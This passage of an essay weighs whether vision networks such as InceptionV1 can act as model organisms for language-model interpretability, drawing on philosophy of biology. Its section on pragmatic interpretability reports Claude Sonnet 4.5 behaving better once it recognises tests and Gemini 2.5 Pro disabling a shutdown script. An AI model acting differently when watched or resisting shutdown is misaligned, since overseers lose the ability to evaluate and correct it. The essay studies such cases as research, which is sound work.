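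Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, had criticised the field more harshly in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of blog posts that he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper accused researchers of choosing flattering examples. Random feature visualizations from a deep layer of Inception-v4, a later relative of InceptionV1, were much harder to describe than the ones usually shown in papers. He accepted that the work on curve detectors left little room for doubt, but thought the task too simple to matter, because people can easily guess how a network might detect a curve. People use neural networks for problems whose solutions they cannot write down, so he expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have mechanisms that nobody would guess.

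This criticism also applies to small language models. Casper's examples included work on induction heads and other simple mechanisms in transformers, so moving from images to text does not answer him unless the problems also become realistic. He objected that toy problems took up most of the field's effort. Such problems have often led scientists to theories that later solved real ones, but this supports using them only as a first step.

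Casper revised his view somewhat in 2024. He sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour, from bare assertion up to a net benefit for safety, and judged that one study had just reached the fourth, useful engineering. Its researchers had extracted concepts from the chess play of AlphaZero, a game-playing network, and used them to teach skilled human players something new. AlphaZero processes the board through convolutional layers, so the most useful result Casper identified came from a network built more like InceptionV1 than like a language model. This suggests that the first useful results need not come from language models, though it doesn't show that image classifiers are good models of them.

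### Pragmatic interpretability

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on a "proxy task" that they can test on today's models, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk about his team's change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

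The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic derived a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misbehaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. This is good evidence against the claim that interpretability has no real uses. The result also came from a frontier model, on a problem that had barely appeared in earlier models, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple vector.

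DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately they reconstructed activations, and later concluded that this had taught it little about what they were good for. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sometimes the team did not need to examine a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

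The team does not count toy models, GPT-2 Small or models with planted faults among its generally useful settings, because researchers can too easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects on such models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard. By the same reasoning, work on InceptionV1 should meet an even higher standard, because InceptionV1 is further from a frontier model than GPT-2 Small is.

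The team also thinks that when researchers study a model far from future systems, most of what they learn about that model is not directly useful, and the value lies in finding out which methods work. It applies this to its own research on language models. If this is right, the same reasoning could also justify studying InceptionV1, provided that somebody then tests the method on a language model.

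Some researchers reject the whole approach. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping the field's tools while judging them by a chosen downstream metric, which it calls "quietly broken". DeepMind's team admits that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark full of them but miss real deception. The team also says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and people who expect to have more time may reasonably put more weight on basic science.

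The success with Sonnet 4.5 has not spread everywhere, either. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that many of the field's findings remain underused in medical AI and autonomous systems because the people who would rely on them cannot certify their validity. The field might benefit from a network that researchers understand well enough to check their methods against.

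Wanting more basic science is not by itself a reason to return to image classifiers. Lindsey's team works mainly from curiosity and finds objective tasks more helpful for checking results than for guiding research. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They could pursue this question because they were among the first people able to examine the internals of a new frontier model.

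## The case for using vision networks as test beds

A researcher can doubt that InceptionV1 resembles a frontier language model and still think image networks are a good place to develop new methods. On this view, researchers can build a tool or form an idea where the work is easiest, then test whether it holds up on a language model.

A commenter on Joseph's 2024 post about Prisma, a library for studying vision transformers, argued that some insights apply to every kind of data but are easier to discover in images than in text.

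### Small models with checkable answers

One reason was size. Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, is not a toy model, but it has only about a billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. It works on a compressed version of the picture, and the autoencoder that compresses it has less than a tenth of Stable Diffusion's parameters. The commenter thought that understanding even the autoencoder well would be a huge deal. This size advantage has since shrunk, because language models with a few billion parameters now outperform GPT-3 on many tests and newer image generators have grown.

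The commenter also pointed out that researchers often know exactly what an image model should produce. An autoencoder's ideal output is its input, so researchers can measure the error at every pixel. Another example is a neural radiance field, a network that stores a single scene in its weights and returns what is at any given point. Researchers can build a scene of any complexity in 3D modelling software, train the network on pictures of it, and compare the network's output at each point with the original scene.

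Language has no equivalent, because nobody knows what probability an ideal model would give to each possible next word. If researchers suppress part of a language model and a word becomes less likely, they can judge whether the direction of the change makes sense, but not whether its size is right. The commenter conceded that none of this is special to images, since people also build text autoencoders. But some image models that people want for other reasons already have these properties.

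The commenter had mainly generators and autoencoders in mind, and much of the argument fails for classifiers. The commenter grouped classification with language modelling as a task whose ideal output is unknown. Researchers know from a photograph's label that "Siberian husky" should get the highest score, but not how much probability an ideal classifier would leave for "Eskimo dog". InceptionV1 is more than a hundred times smaller than Stable Diffusion, but sorting photographs into a thousand classes is no longer impressive.

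The early layers of classifiers offer a partial substitute for known outputs. Cammarata and colleagues could draw a curve of any angle and radius and predict which detectors should fire. InceptionV1's curve detectors also form a family arranged by orientation, so researchers can check whether an extra one found by a sparse autoencoder fits. Most features in a language model don't come in families that anyone could lay out beforehand. These checks make InceptionV1 a reasonable place to test whether a tool misses features, as long as a person can draw them.

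### Concepts without names

The commenter's other reason was that language may look easier to interpret than it is. Researchers who study circuits usually begin with a concept they have already named. A well-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification, which lets a model complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Nobody looks for the circuit that identifies "frobnoloids", the commenter's invented word for a category that helps a model predict text but that people have never named.

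Work on sparse autoencoders may have the same bias, if researchers count a feature as interpretable partly because it matches a familiar concept. When something in the model doesn't match one, they may be tempted to blame the method or call the model's behaviour bizarre. The commenter expected that these unnamed concepts account for much of what makes language models better than older AI, and that researchers will therefore have to deal with them eventually.

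The problem arises earlier with images, because people have few words for what they see. Painters, photographers and lighting experts each have a specialised vocabulary, but the commenter doubted that these cover much of what people see. Looking at generated pictures, the commenter kept noticing things the model could do but couldn't say what they were.

A reply under the post went further, arguing that anyone who studies a language model starts with material that people have already sorted into human concepts. Future AI systems, it added, may take in data that people have no words for, much as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles sense magnetic fields. Methods for language would then be a special case of methods that work without ready-made words. The reply also suggested that DINO, a vision model trained without labels or captions, may be harder to understand than CLIP, which learned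 from captions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which compares six vision transformers, gives that suggestion mixed support, since the models trained with language were also hard to interpret.

This argument is weaker for classifiers, as the commenter acknowledged. ImageNet's classes are familiar by design, so many of the later features have obvious names, such as "floppy ear detector". The fixed list of classes can also hide what a network has represented. In one of Joseph's examples, a vision transformer limited to the same thousand classes gave the label "abaya", a robe worn by some Muslim women, to a picture of children playing with a lion. Joseph suspected that the children's ethnicity was the reason.

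Still, InceptionV1 has some features that researchers had no ready name or explanation for. They had to coin the name "high-low frequency detector", and Cammarata and colleagues could describe combing without settling on an explanation for it. Researchers found both by looking at what neurons responded to, rather than by searching for concepts from a list. It would be good if more research on language models worked this way. But nobody in the thread offered evidence that practice with unnamed visual concepts makes researchers better at finding unnamed concepts in text, and the reply presented its ideas as intuitions.

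### How the work differs in practice

Joseph compared vision interpretability to language interpretability seen in a fun-house mirror. Many techniques carry over because vision transformers are built much like language models.

The logit lens applies a language model's final step to the residual stream partway through the network, to show which words the model would predict at that point. Joseph adapted it to a vision transformer, which classifies an image using a special class token that gathers information from the whole image. The other tokens represent tiles of the image, and training never requires them to name anything. Joseph treated each of them as if it were the class token. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the tiles showing the cat were labelled "cat" and those showing the toilet "toilet". Partway through the network, the prediction for the cat was "dog", but it changed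 to "cat" one block later.

Activation patching also worked. When Joseph replaced a single attention head's output to the class token, the network's prediction changed from tabby cat to Border collie.

A language model looks up each token in a fixed table of vectors, whereas a vision transformer computes its vectors from pixels, so researchers can't list all its possible inputs. In most language models, each token can use information only from earlier tokens, but the tiles of an image can all use information from one another. Joseph expected diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which produce a picture by removing noise over many steps, to require a larger conceptual leap.

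All this favours vision transformers over InceptionV1, which has no attention heads, residual stream or class token and so cannot be used to test tools that act on those parts. InceptionV1 is still suitable for testing tools that treat a layer's activations as a list of numbers, such as sparse autoencoders, and methods for analysing the weights between neurons. The methods in Joseph's examples all moved from language to vision. This shows that methods can transfer between the two, but it is weak evidence that vision is the better place to invent them.

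### Choosing an animal for one trait

Biologists often choose an animal to study without assuming that it is typical. The physiologist August Krogh wrote in 1929 that for many problems there would be some animal "on which it can be most conveniently studied". He had studied breathing in tortoises with Christian Bohr. A tortoise's windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, which made it easier to study each lung separately.

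The best-known case is the giant axon of the squid. An axon is the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals, and this one can be almost a millimetre thick, hundreds of times thicker than most human axons. Physiologists chose the squid for this unusual size, which let them slide an electrode inside the axon, hold the voltage across its membrane at a chosen level, and measure the current that flowed. They could not yet use this technique, called the voltage clamp, on ordinary axons.

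Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) call such animals Krogh organisms. They tend to lack the standardised strains and shared infrastructure of model organisms, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they usually don't support generalisations as model organisms can. Critics of Krogh's principle object that it encourages people to generalise from the convenient animal anyway. In *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, Green and colleagues reply that the principle is a heuristic and should be read in the context where Krogh and others used it. It recommends where to start on a problem but doesn't establish how widely the answer applies.

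A model organism also has to have the trait being studied. Clark, Hutchinson and Garland (2022) note that frogs and kangaroos are good models for jumping, but that researchers are unlikely to learn much about it from a turtle. InceptionV1 is similarly unsuited to research on deception. Its most promising trait is probably its wiring, because researchers can read circuits such as those of the curve detectors directly from the fixed weights. InceptionV1 is therefore a good choice for studying how a network builds a complex feature from simple ones, as the squid was for studying nerve signals.

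This doesn't justify making InceptionV1 the field's standard network. Clark and colleagues point out that Krogh gave his advice about convenient animals right after urging physiologists to study a wide range of them, at a time when most worked on very few. Following the same advice in interpretability would mean picking a different network for each problem.

### Networks as Krogh organisms

Mahi Hardalupas applied Krogh's idea to neural networks in a 2021 University of Pittsburgh dissertation, *How Neural is a Neural Net?* Neuroscientists and psychologists use deep networks as stand-ins for human and animal minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardalupas argued that these networks are more like Krogh organisms than model organisms, because there is no principled way to determine which organisms or phenomena the results should extend to. The networks are aimed at particular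 problems and have a narrow target.

The encyclopedia gives several reasons to doubt how far results from such networks apply to brains. Animals used as model organisms belong to groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits the species and traits a result might apply to, but a deep network shares no ancestor with a brain. Researchers also only partly understand how these networks work, and engineers often deliberately designed them to perform a function differently from a brain.

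Some of these objections weaken when the target is another network that learned its weights in the same way. Researchers with access to both networks can read every weight and activation, which nobody can do with a human brain, and they can run the same tool on each and compare the results. They can often check in an afternoon whether a finding from one network holds in the other, while an inference from a network to a brain may remain unconfirmed for years.

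Even if an interpretability tool is easy to run on a language model, nobody has an independent record of what it should find there. InceptionV1's curve detectors provide such a record for a vision network, though on a small scale, and this is the best reason to use vision networks as test beds.

Hardalupas's main objection still applies. Someone who wants to extend a finding from InceptionV1 has to say which networks it should cover, and "all deep networks" is a guess until researchers have looked at more of them. Calling InceptionV1 a Krogh organism avoids that guess but requires giving up the claim that its features are typical.

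### Building tools for use elsewhere

Biologists also use organisms to make research tools that they then use in other species. Philosophers of biology call this preparative experimentation. For example, Andrea Brand and Norbert Perrimon introduced the UAS-GAL4 system in fruit flies in 1993 to switch on a chosen gene in a chosen tissue.

The system needs two lines of flies. In one line, only a particular tissue, such as the developing eye, makes GAL4, a yeast protein that switches genes on. The other line carries the gene of interest next to UAS, the stretch of DNA that GAL4 binds to. The gene stays off in flies with only one of these parts. When researchers cross the two lines, the offspring switch the gene on only in that tissue. A laboratory with a hundred GAL4 lines can therefore test any new gene in a hundred different places by making one UAS line.

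Researchers later used the system in zebrafish. It works there, but the fish's cells can gradually shut down the inserted UAS sequence by attaching chemical marks called methyl groups to its DNA. Fruit flies barely use this form of control, so researchers had not seen the problem during years of successful use in flies.

The GAL4 example is encouraging for anyone developing interpretability tools on images, because nobody had to show that flies are good models of fish before using the tool in fish. But the tool did depend on some similarity between them. GAL4 works in both because yeast, insects and vertebrates inherited much the same machinery for switching genes on. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder works only if the network stores features as directions and has only a few of them active at a time. If language models did not do this, sparse autoencoders would fail on them however well they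 worked on InceptionV1.

A vision network must resemble a language model more closely to be useful for judging interpretability tools than for building them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how rabbits, and later the frog *Xenopus*, were used as living instruments to test for pregnancy. The frog responded reliably to human hormones, so its response was evidence about the woman, even though nobody thought of it as a model of human reproduction. Similarly, a vision network can show which interpretability tools are good only if a tool's performance on it is reliably linked to the tool's performance on a language model.

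There is reason to doubt that a tool's results on vision networks automatically carry over to language models. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that, even among small language models, how easily a planted quirk could be detected depended heavily on how it had been trained in. A tool's failure on InceptionV1 is probably more informative than its success. Researchers already know what to look for in that network's curve detectors, so recovering them is an easy test, and a tool that fails it shouldn't be trusted on a language model without a good explanation for the failure.

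### Where the three positions disagree

People who think vision findings generalise, people who would study language models directly and people who want a test bed can agree about every experiment on InceptionV1 and still disagree about what to work on next. Their disagreements mostly concern these questions:

- What justifies extending a result from one network to another? Biologists can appeal to common descent, and believers in universality to similar training and similar data. A test bed needs weaker grounds, though the case of the zebrafish suggests that it needs some.

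- How often do such extensions succeed? If nine in ten fail, even a plausible argument for the next one deserves little confidence. That rate would be disastrous for someone who relied on InceptionV1 without checking, but someone who tries every tool on a language model anyway might put up with it.

- Do vision and language networks learn the same features? Universality in its strong form depends on this. The case for a test bed could survive if they shared none.

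- Do methods developed on one kind of network work on the other? Here the test-bed position is the most exposed, because if tools rarely survive the move, there is little reason to build them on images.

- Does a finding in a small network hold in a large one? This also troubles researchers who work on small language models. For InceptionV1 it adds a complication, since a finding that fails to appear in a frontier model may have failed because of the model's size or because the model deals in text.

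## How biologists justify extrapolating from one species to another

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what justifies applying a finding in one species to another. In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie (2015) argue that a fruit fly supports conclusions about other things in a different way from a set of equations. Their account is fairly easy to try out on neural networks because they ask only what makes such inferences reasonable and set aside what models are.

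### Equations and fruit flies

Their example of a theoretical model comes from the Adriatic. Fishing there almost stopped during the First World War, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predators made up a larger share of the fish just afterwards. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, imagined a simplified sea with V prey and P predators:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

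Prey multiply at rate r, and predators catch them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet. Predators convert prey into new predators with efficiency b and die at rate m. The two populations rise and fall out of step, and over a full cycle they average m/(ab) prey and r/a predators. Fishing that removes both at rate f lowers r by f and raises m by f, so the averages become (m + f)/(ab) and (r − f)/a. Fishing therefore helps the prey, and stopping it helps the predators, as D'Ancona had observed. (One sentence in Levy and Currie's paper has this the wrong way round, but the passage they quote from Volterra has it right.)

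Volterra chose every term in his predator-prey equations. He could apply them to Adriatic fish populations because he knew which features the two shared, above all that predators do well when prey are plentiful and prey do badly when predators are plentiful. Levy and Currie call this reasoning by explicit analogy. The same reasoning should work for any system with the same structure.

Thomas Hunt Morgan's group caught their first fruit flies on window sills and in backyards, bred standard strains from them, and applied what they learned about heredity to moths, pigeons, cats and several plants. According to Levy and Currie, the group treated the fly as a specimen of a much larger class, perhaps all sexually reproducing species. The group had no list of features that flies share with these other species.

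An organism can also serve the purpose that Volterra's equations served. In 1977 Michael Wade bred flour beetles under different selection regimes to study how selection between groups compares with selection between individuals. The beetles were only a convenient way to set up the situation he wanted to study, and he did not think his results applied especially to them.

InceptionV1 can be used as an illustration of a general principle or as a specimen. It can illustrate that a high-dimensional space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. This principle is like Volterra's equations because it doesn't depend on the example and holds for vectors in any network. InceptionV1 is used as a specimen when someone finds a circuit in its weights and expects a similar one in a language model.

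### Three routes to another species

Belonging to the same class is not enough, so Levy and Currie describe three ways of extrapolating from a specimen to other species. The most obvious is to check the other species directly. A geneticist who finds a DNA sequence in flies can search for it in mice and test whether it does the same job there. This is common practice, but Levy and Currie don't count it as modelling, because the evidence about mice comes from mice and the work on flies only suggested what to look for.

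Biologists also justify extrapolation with what they call circumstantial evidence, meaning rough evidence that a group of organisms is alike in some related respect. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working mainly on the squid's giant axon, showed that a nerve impulse arises because the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium rises and falls in turn. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects in cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, algae and mammalian hearts. From these similarities, Hodgkin and Huxley concluded that the basic mechanism "may be the same" in these tissues, though the exact values might differ.

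The last route is shared ancestry, which Levy and Currie consider almost unique to biology. Biologists often combine it with circumstantial evidence.

Jessica Bolker and Rudolf Raff made a common complaint about model organisms in 1997, arguing that species which are easy to experiment on tend to lack features that are common in nature, such as complex life cycles. Levy and Currie's view of organisms as specimens explains the complaint, because a biased sample limits how far the findings apply. InceptionV1 may have the same problem, since researchers also chose it partly for convenience.

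### Do organisms represent their targets?

Ankeny and Leonelli think that a model organism represents other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that explanations based on shared ancestry pay too little attention to how biologists work. Biologists build what Ankeny and Leonelli call a repertoire around an organism, including standard strains, databases, shared methods and background theory. Ankeny and Leonelli also argue that biologists who borrow even a technique, such as a way of mapping genes, assume that the organism it came from is representative. If they are right, people who use vision networks only as test beds make the same assumption.

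Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, sides with Ankeny and Leonelli but thinks they leave out a step. He uses a theory of representation by the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, in which a model refers to a target and highlights certain of its own properties. A "key" then translates those properties into others, which scientists attribute to the target. A map's legend is one such key. Someone can read a treasure map correctly, dig at the X and find nothing, because the map itself can be wrong.

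Sartori complains that biologists often skip the first task, which is to say what a finding in flies would mean as a claim about people before asking whether that claim is true. Until they have done this, the background knowledge in a repertoire is useless. The same goes for networks. Nobody can test whether a text-only language model has curve detectors until someone says what a curve corresponds to in text.

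In *Representing with model organisms*, Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025) agree with Levy and Currie that organisms are not models, but think that biologists use them to build models. They call the organism a "carrier" and take the model to be some part of it together with an interpretation. They compare this to a hydraulic computer of the 1950s in which water flowing between reservoirs represented money flowing through an economy. The pump that kept the water moving didn't represent anything, so it was not part of the model.

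Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda conclude in a follow-up, *Modeling versatility as the hallmark of model organisms*, that scope is a property of each model, not of the organism. The same mouse might serve as one model that holds only for mice and their near relatives and as another that holds for all animals.

Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "model", but the point about scope matters for InceptionV1. If it is right, there's no single answer to how well InceptionV1 represents other networks, and a good case for generalizing from one of its circuits doesn't support generalizing from another.

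### Causal disanalogy and the extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, are much more sceptical about animal research. They doubt that animals are a good way to test hypotheses about people, though they accept that animals are a good source of hypotheses. Elie Metchnikoff, for example, developed his theory of immunity after watching cells digest things in a starfish larva, although human immune cells work by different mechanisms.

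Suppose an animal and a human share some properties, and the animal also has property f. LaFollette and Shanks set three conditions for concluding that the human probably has f too. The shared properties must be causal, they must be causally connected with f, and there must be no causally relevant differences between the two species. They expect most animal models to fail the third condition.

LaFollette and Shanks call it the "modeller's functional fallacy" to infer a shared mechanism from a shared function. Their main example is the toxic compound phenol. Humans, rats, pigs and cats all get rid of it by attaching another molecule that makes it easier to excrete. Humans process 80% of it with sulphate and 12% with glucuronic acid, while rats process 45% with sulphate and 40% with glucuronic acid. Pigs use glucuronic acid for about 95%, whereas cats are deficient in that reaction. A researcher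 who worked out the mechanism in pigs and assumed that humans use the same one would be badly wrong. Lungs are another example, since air moves in one direction through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's, but both fully oxygenate the blood.

Partial similarity may not help much either. If one system has mechanisms a, b, c, d and e, and another has a, b, c, x and y, the shared mechanisms will behave the same way in both only if they don't depend on the others. *Causal Disanalogy I*, a chapter from the same philosophers' book *Brute Science*, describes several ways extrapolation can fail. One species may lack a part, as rats lack a gall bladder. The same parts may be connected differently. The experiment itself may also introduce a difference, for example if laboratory rats take in a toxin by a different route than people do.

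Researchers can be confident that an animal and humans have no relevant differences only after testing people, but they use animals largely to avoid those tests. Once they know enough about humans to trust results from the animal, they have probably learned most of what they were using the animal to find out. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

The argument is powerful, but the third condition is too strict. The chapter acknowledges that exact causal similarity is an "incredibly strong condition" even within a species. By that standard, doctors could learn little about their next patient from a drug trial on other people. Researchers need a way to tell which differences matter for extrapolation.

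### Comparative process tracing

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Steel gives an account of how extrapolation can be justified. He begins with the default that many scientists seem to use, which he calls simple induction. They assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in a review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, that this has the odd consequence of making extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least about the two populations.

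Steel's alternative is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the model organism, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. This avoids the circularity if they can examine those stages in the target without running the whole experiment there.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but something else might explain this, and feeding the poisons to volunteers would be unethical. Researchers therefore have to work out whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or like mice.

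The body processes aflatoxins in two phases, and species are likely to differ in how they metabolize them. The first phase is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, but rats and humans do not. In rat liver cells, the resulting compound attaches to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which also appears in human cells in a dish. Researchers concluded that rats are a better model for humans than mice are, although they had not observed the whole process in a person.

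Biologists can sometimes save more work by comparing a late stage. If any difference in the early stages must show up later, a match at the late stage makes it unnecessary to check the earlier ones. But they need good grounds for believing that early differences would show up, because different early stages could lead to the same late stage. Inferring that the early stages match from a late match alone would repeat the functional fallacy.

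Comparative process tracing only partly solves the problem, because researchers have to know where differences between species are likely. Those studying aflatoxins could draw on a great deal of earlier work on metabolism. After reading Steel's book, Trott thought that many, perhaps most, extrapolations in biology and social science are premature. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Francesco Guala calls Steel's account the best analysis of these inferences so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it.

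### Applying the routes to networks

Researchers who have a language model's weights can test hypotheses on the model directly, so they don't need to establish beforehand that it resembles InceptionV1. This mostly avoids the extrapolator's circle. It also means that InceptionV1 serves mainly as a source of hypotheses, as starfish did for Metchnikoff, and much less as evidence about the language model.

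The extrapolator's circle becomes a problem again when researchers can't study the target directly. Outside researchers can't inspect models whose developers keep the weights private, and nobody can inspect a model that doesn't exist yet. Safety researchers care a lot about future models, so they can't avoid extrapolating, but they could extrapolate from today's language models instead of InceptionV1.

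Circumstantial evidence requires a rough similarity across a range of networks that includes the target. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for this sort of uniformity in about the easiest case there is, attention heads that look at the previous token. For each head h he measured the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it, in a sentence of n tokens:

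R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

Trott did this for nine training runs of each of four small language models from the Pythia family, which have between 14 million and 410 million parameters and were trained on the same data. Such heads consistently emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their location in the model was much less consistent and could differ even between runs of the same model. He measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in every model.

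If findings generalise this unevenly among close relatives, it makes little sense to ask whether a circuit "transfers" without saying in what respect. Trott lists five ways two circuits may be alike. They may do the same thing, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other parts of their models in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space.

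High-low frequency detectors do well by these standards across several vision networks, matching in function, wiring and mostly in depth. This is decent circumstantial evidence about image classifiers but very weak evidence about language models, because the comparison didn't include any. Hodgkin and Huxley could generalise so widely because earlier experiments already covered frogs and algae. If all the evidence had come from squid and cuttlefish, they would have had much less reason to mention mammals.

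Interpretability researchers have an advantage over biologists in filling such gaps. *On model organisms*, a LessWrong post, observes that with enough money they can reproduce something like a developer's training process, whereas biologists can't create a new species. Researchers could, for example, train a transformer on the same photographs as InceptionV1, and then on captions as well, to see at which step a finding stops holding.

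Some people expect automated tools to make such extrapolation unnecessary by finding the circuits in each new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to explain the similarities and differences those tools found. That seems right, but tools that were easy to run on each new model would certainly leave less practical reason to extrapolate from an old image classifier.

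### A worked example with two spellings

In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other and later merge. A researcher might want to claim that a language model handles "colour" and "color" in the same way.

The claim first needs a key in Sartori's sense. The two spellings correspond to the two directions, and a feature active for both spellings corresponds to the neurons that respond to either head. The weights are harder to translate because a transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream rather than through direct connections between neurons. The researcher might treat the effect that artificially changing one feature has on another as the counterpart of a weight.

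The next job is to work out where the networks are likely to differ, and to check those places:

1. Separate detection. If the vocabulary has one token for each spelling, the model looks up a different vector for each before any layer has done anything. Finding two separate representations is therefore almost no evidence for the claim.

2. Inhibition. This is a likely point of difference. A patch of a photograph can look a bit like a head facing left and a bit like one facing right, so it is useful to suppress the weaker candidate. A token is never ambiguous between two spellings, and the model may have no use for inhibition here. The researcher can strengthen the "colour" feature while the model reads "color" and see whether the "color" feature weakens.

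3. Merging. Training may have given both spellings nearly the same vector in the lookup table, in which case no circuit has to merge them. The researcher needs to show that the shared feature arises in a later layer, and that suppressing the "color" feature stops "color" from activating it.

4. Dependence on the rest of the text. Attention heads can bring in information from earlier words, such as signs that the writer is British, so the interventions have to work in many different texts. This is LaFollette and Shanks's worry about shared parts that depend on unshared ones.

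Swapping the spellings and checking that the model's later predictions hardly change would be quicker. But this tests a late stage in the process, and it wouldn't distinguish a model with the full circuit from one with almost identical vectors for both words, because both would pass.

The outcome may well be mixed. If the model merges the spellings in a later layer but shows no inhibition, the original claim is false, but a narrower claim about merging still holds. The researcher could then reasonably hypothesize that networks develop the inhibition only when the input can be ambiguous.

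Once the researcher has made these checks, the conclusion about the language model rests on experiments on that model. The work on InceptionV1 greatly narrows the search. Lindsey and colleagues' replacement network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, which make about 450 trillion possible pairs, too many for anyone to look through for a pattern. The dog-head circuit suggests which few features to look for, how they should affect one another and what would count as failure. When only a model's developer can examine its internals, nobody else can run these tests, and the circuit gives outside researchers a hypothesis but hardly any evidence.

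## Phylogenetic bracketing and whether neural networks have ancestors

Fossils rarely preserve muscles, glands or hearts, so palaeontologists who want to know about these soft parts are in much the same position as researchers who can't look inside a private model. They usually rely on shared ancestry to infer what they can't see, a basis for extrapolating between species that Levy and Currie consider almost unique to biology. If neural networks had something like ancestors, researchers might be able to use the same method to judge when to expect a finding from InceptionV1 in a language model.

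### Dinosaurs between birds and crocodiles

*The Extant Phylogenetic Bracket and The Importance of Reconstructing Soft Tissues* (Witmer, 1995) set out the method for extinct animals. Birds and crocodiles are the closest living relatives of the extinct dinosaurs. The crocodile line split off before the first dinosaur, and birds are descended from dinosaurs, so they branch off on either side of an animal like *Tyrannosaurus*. Anything that birds and crocodiles both inherited from their last common ancestor existed before dinosaurs appeared, so *Tyrannosaurus* should have had it too, unless its own line lost it.

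The method works in three steps. Anatomists dissect birds and crocodiles to find out which marks a soft tissue leaves on bone, such as the scar where a muscle attaches. If the tissue and its mark match in both groups, they propose that the common ancestor had them. They then test this by looking for the mark in fossils. How much the answer is worth depends on what the living relatives have:

- Level I: both birds and crocodiles have the tissue and its mark, and so the bracket supports the inference. *Tyrannosaurus* had eyeballs, for example, because both living groups have them and its skull has the sockets.

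- Level II: only one of the two has the tissue, which leaves the common ancestor's condition uncertain. Birds have air sacs that hollow out their vertebrae and crocodiles do not. But the cavities in *Tyrannosaurus* vertebrae look so much like those of birds that most of the doubt disappears.

- Level III: neither has it, so the bracket counts against the trait and the fossil has to make the case alone. No living bird or crocodile has horns like those of *Triceratops*, but the bony cores of its horns survive.

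A prime after the number means the tissue left no mark on the fossil. *Arthrological reconstructions of the pterosaur neck* applies all six levels to extinct flying reptiles, using dissections of a caiman and seventeen birds. A four-chambered heart in *Tyrannosaurus* is a level I′ inference, since crocodilians and birds both have one but it leaves no mark on bone.

Most extinct relatives of birds and crocodiles had a large opening in the snout in front of the eye, and palaeontologists disagreed about whether it held a gland, a muscle or an air sac. Witmer developed the method to settle this question. Palaeontologists had long left birds out of the comparison, although birds still have the outer opening and crocodiles have lost it. Witmer (1997), in *The Evolution of the Antorbital Cavity of Archosaurs*, compared both groups and concluded that the extinct animals had all three tissues, but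 that the space held the air sac, because only the air sac leaves its marks on the opening and the space behind it.

A mistake about soft tissue can undermine much of the work that builds on it. Osvaldo Reig, who argued for the gland, proposed in 1970 that it excreted salt and that its enlargement marked when these reptiles moved to drier uplands and became the dominant predators there. If the space held air instead, there is no reason to believe either claim.

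Even a well-supported inference can be wrong. Stevens (2013), in *The Articulation of Sauropod Necks*, stresses that the method still yields guesses, though better-informed ones. *The appendicular myology of Stegoceras validum*, on the limb muscles of a dome-headed dinosaur, uses the bracket as a good null model, a starting assumption that evidence can overturn, because living animals have changed shape and probably their muscles too. For example, palaeontologists knew *Spinosaurus* mainly from skull fragments and gave it the long, strong hind legs of its relatives, until a find published in 2014 included the legs, which were fairly weak.

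### Why inheritance supports the inference

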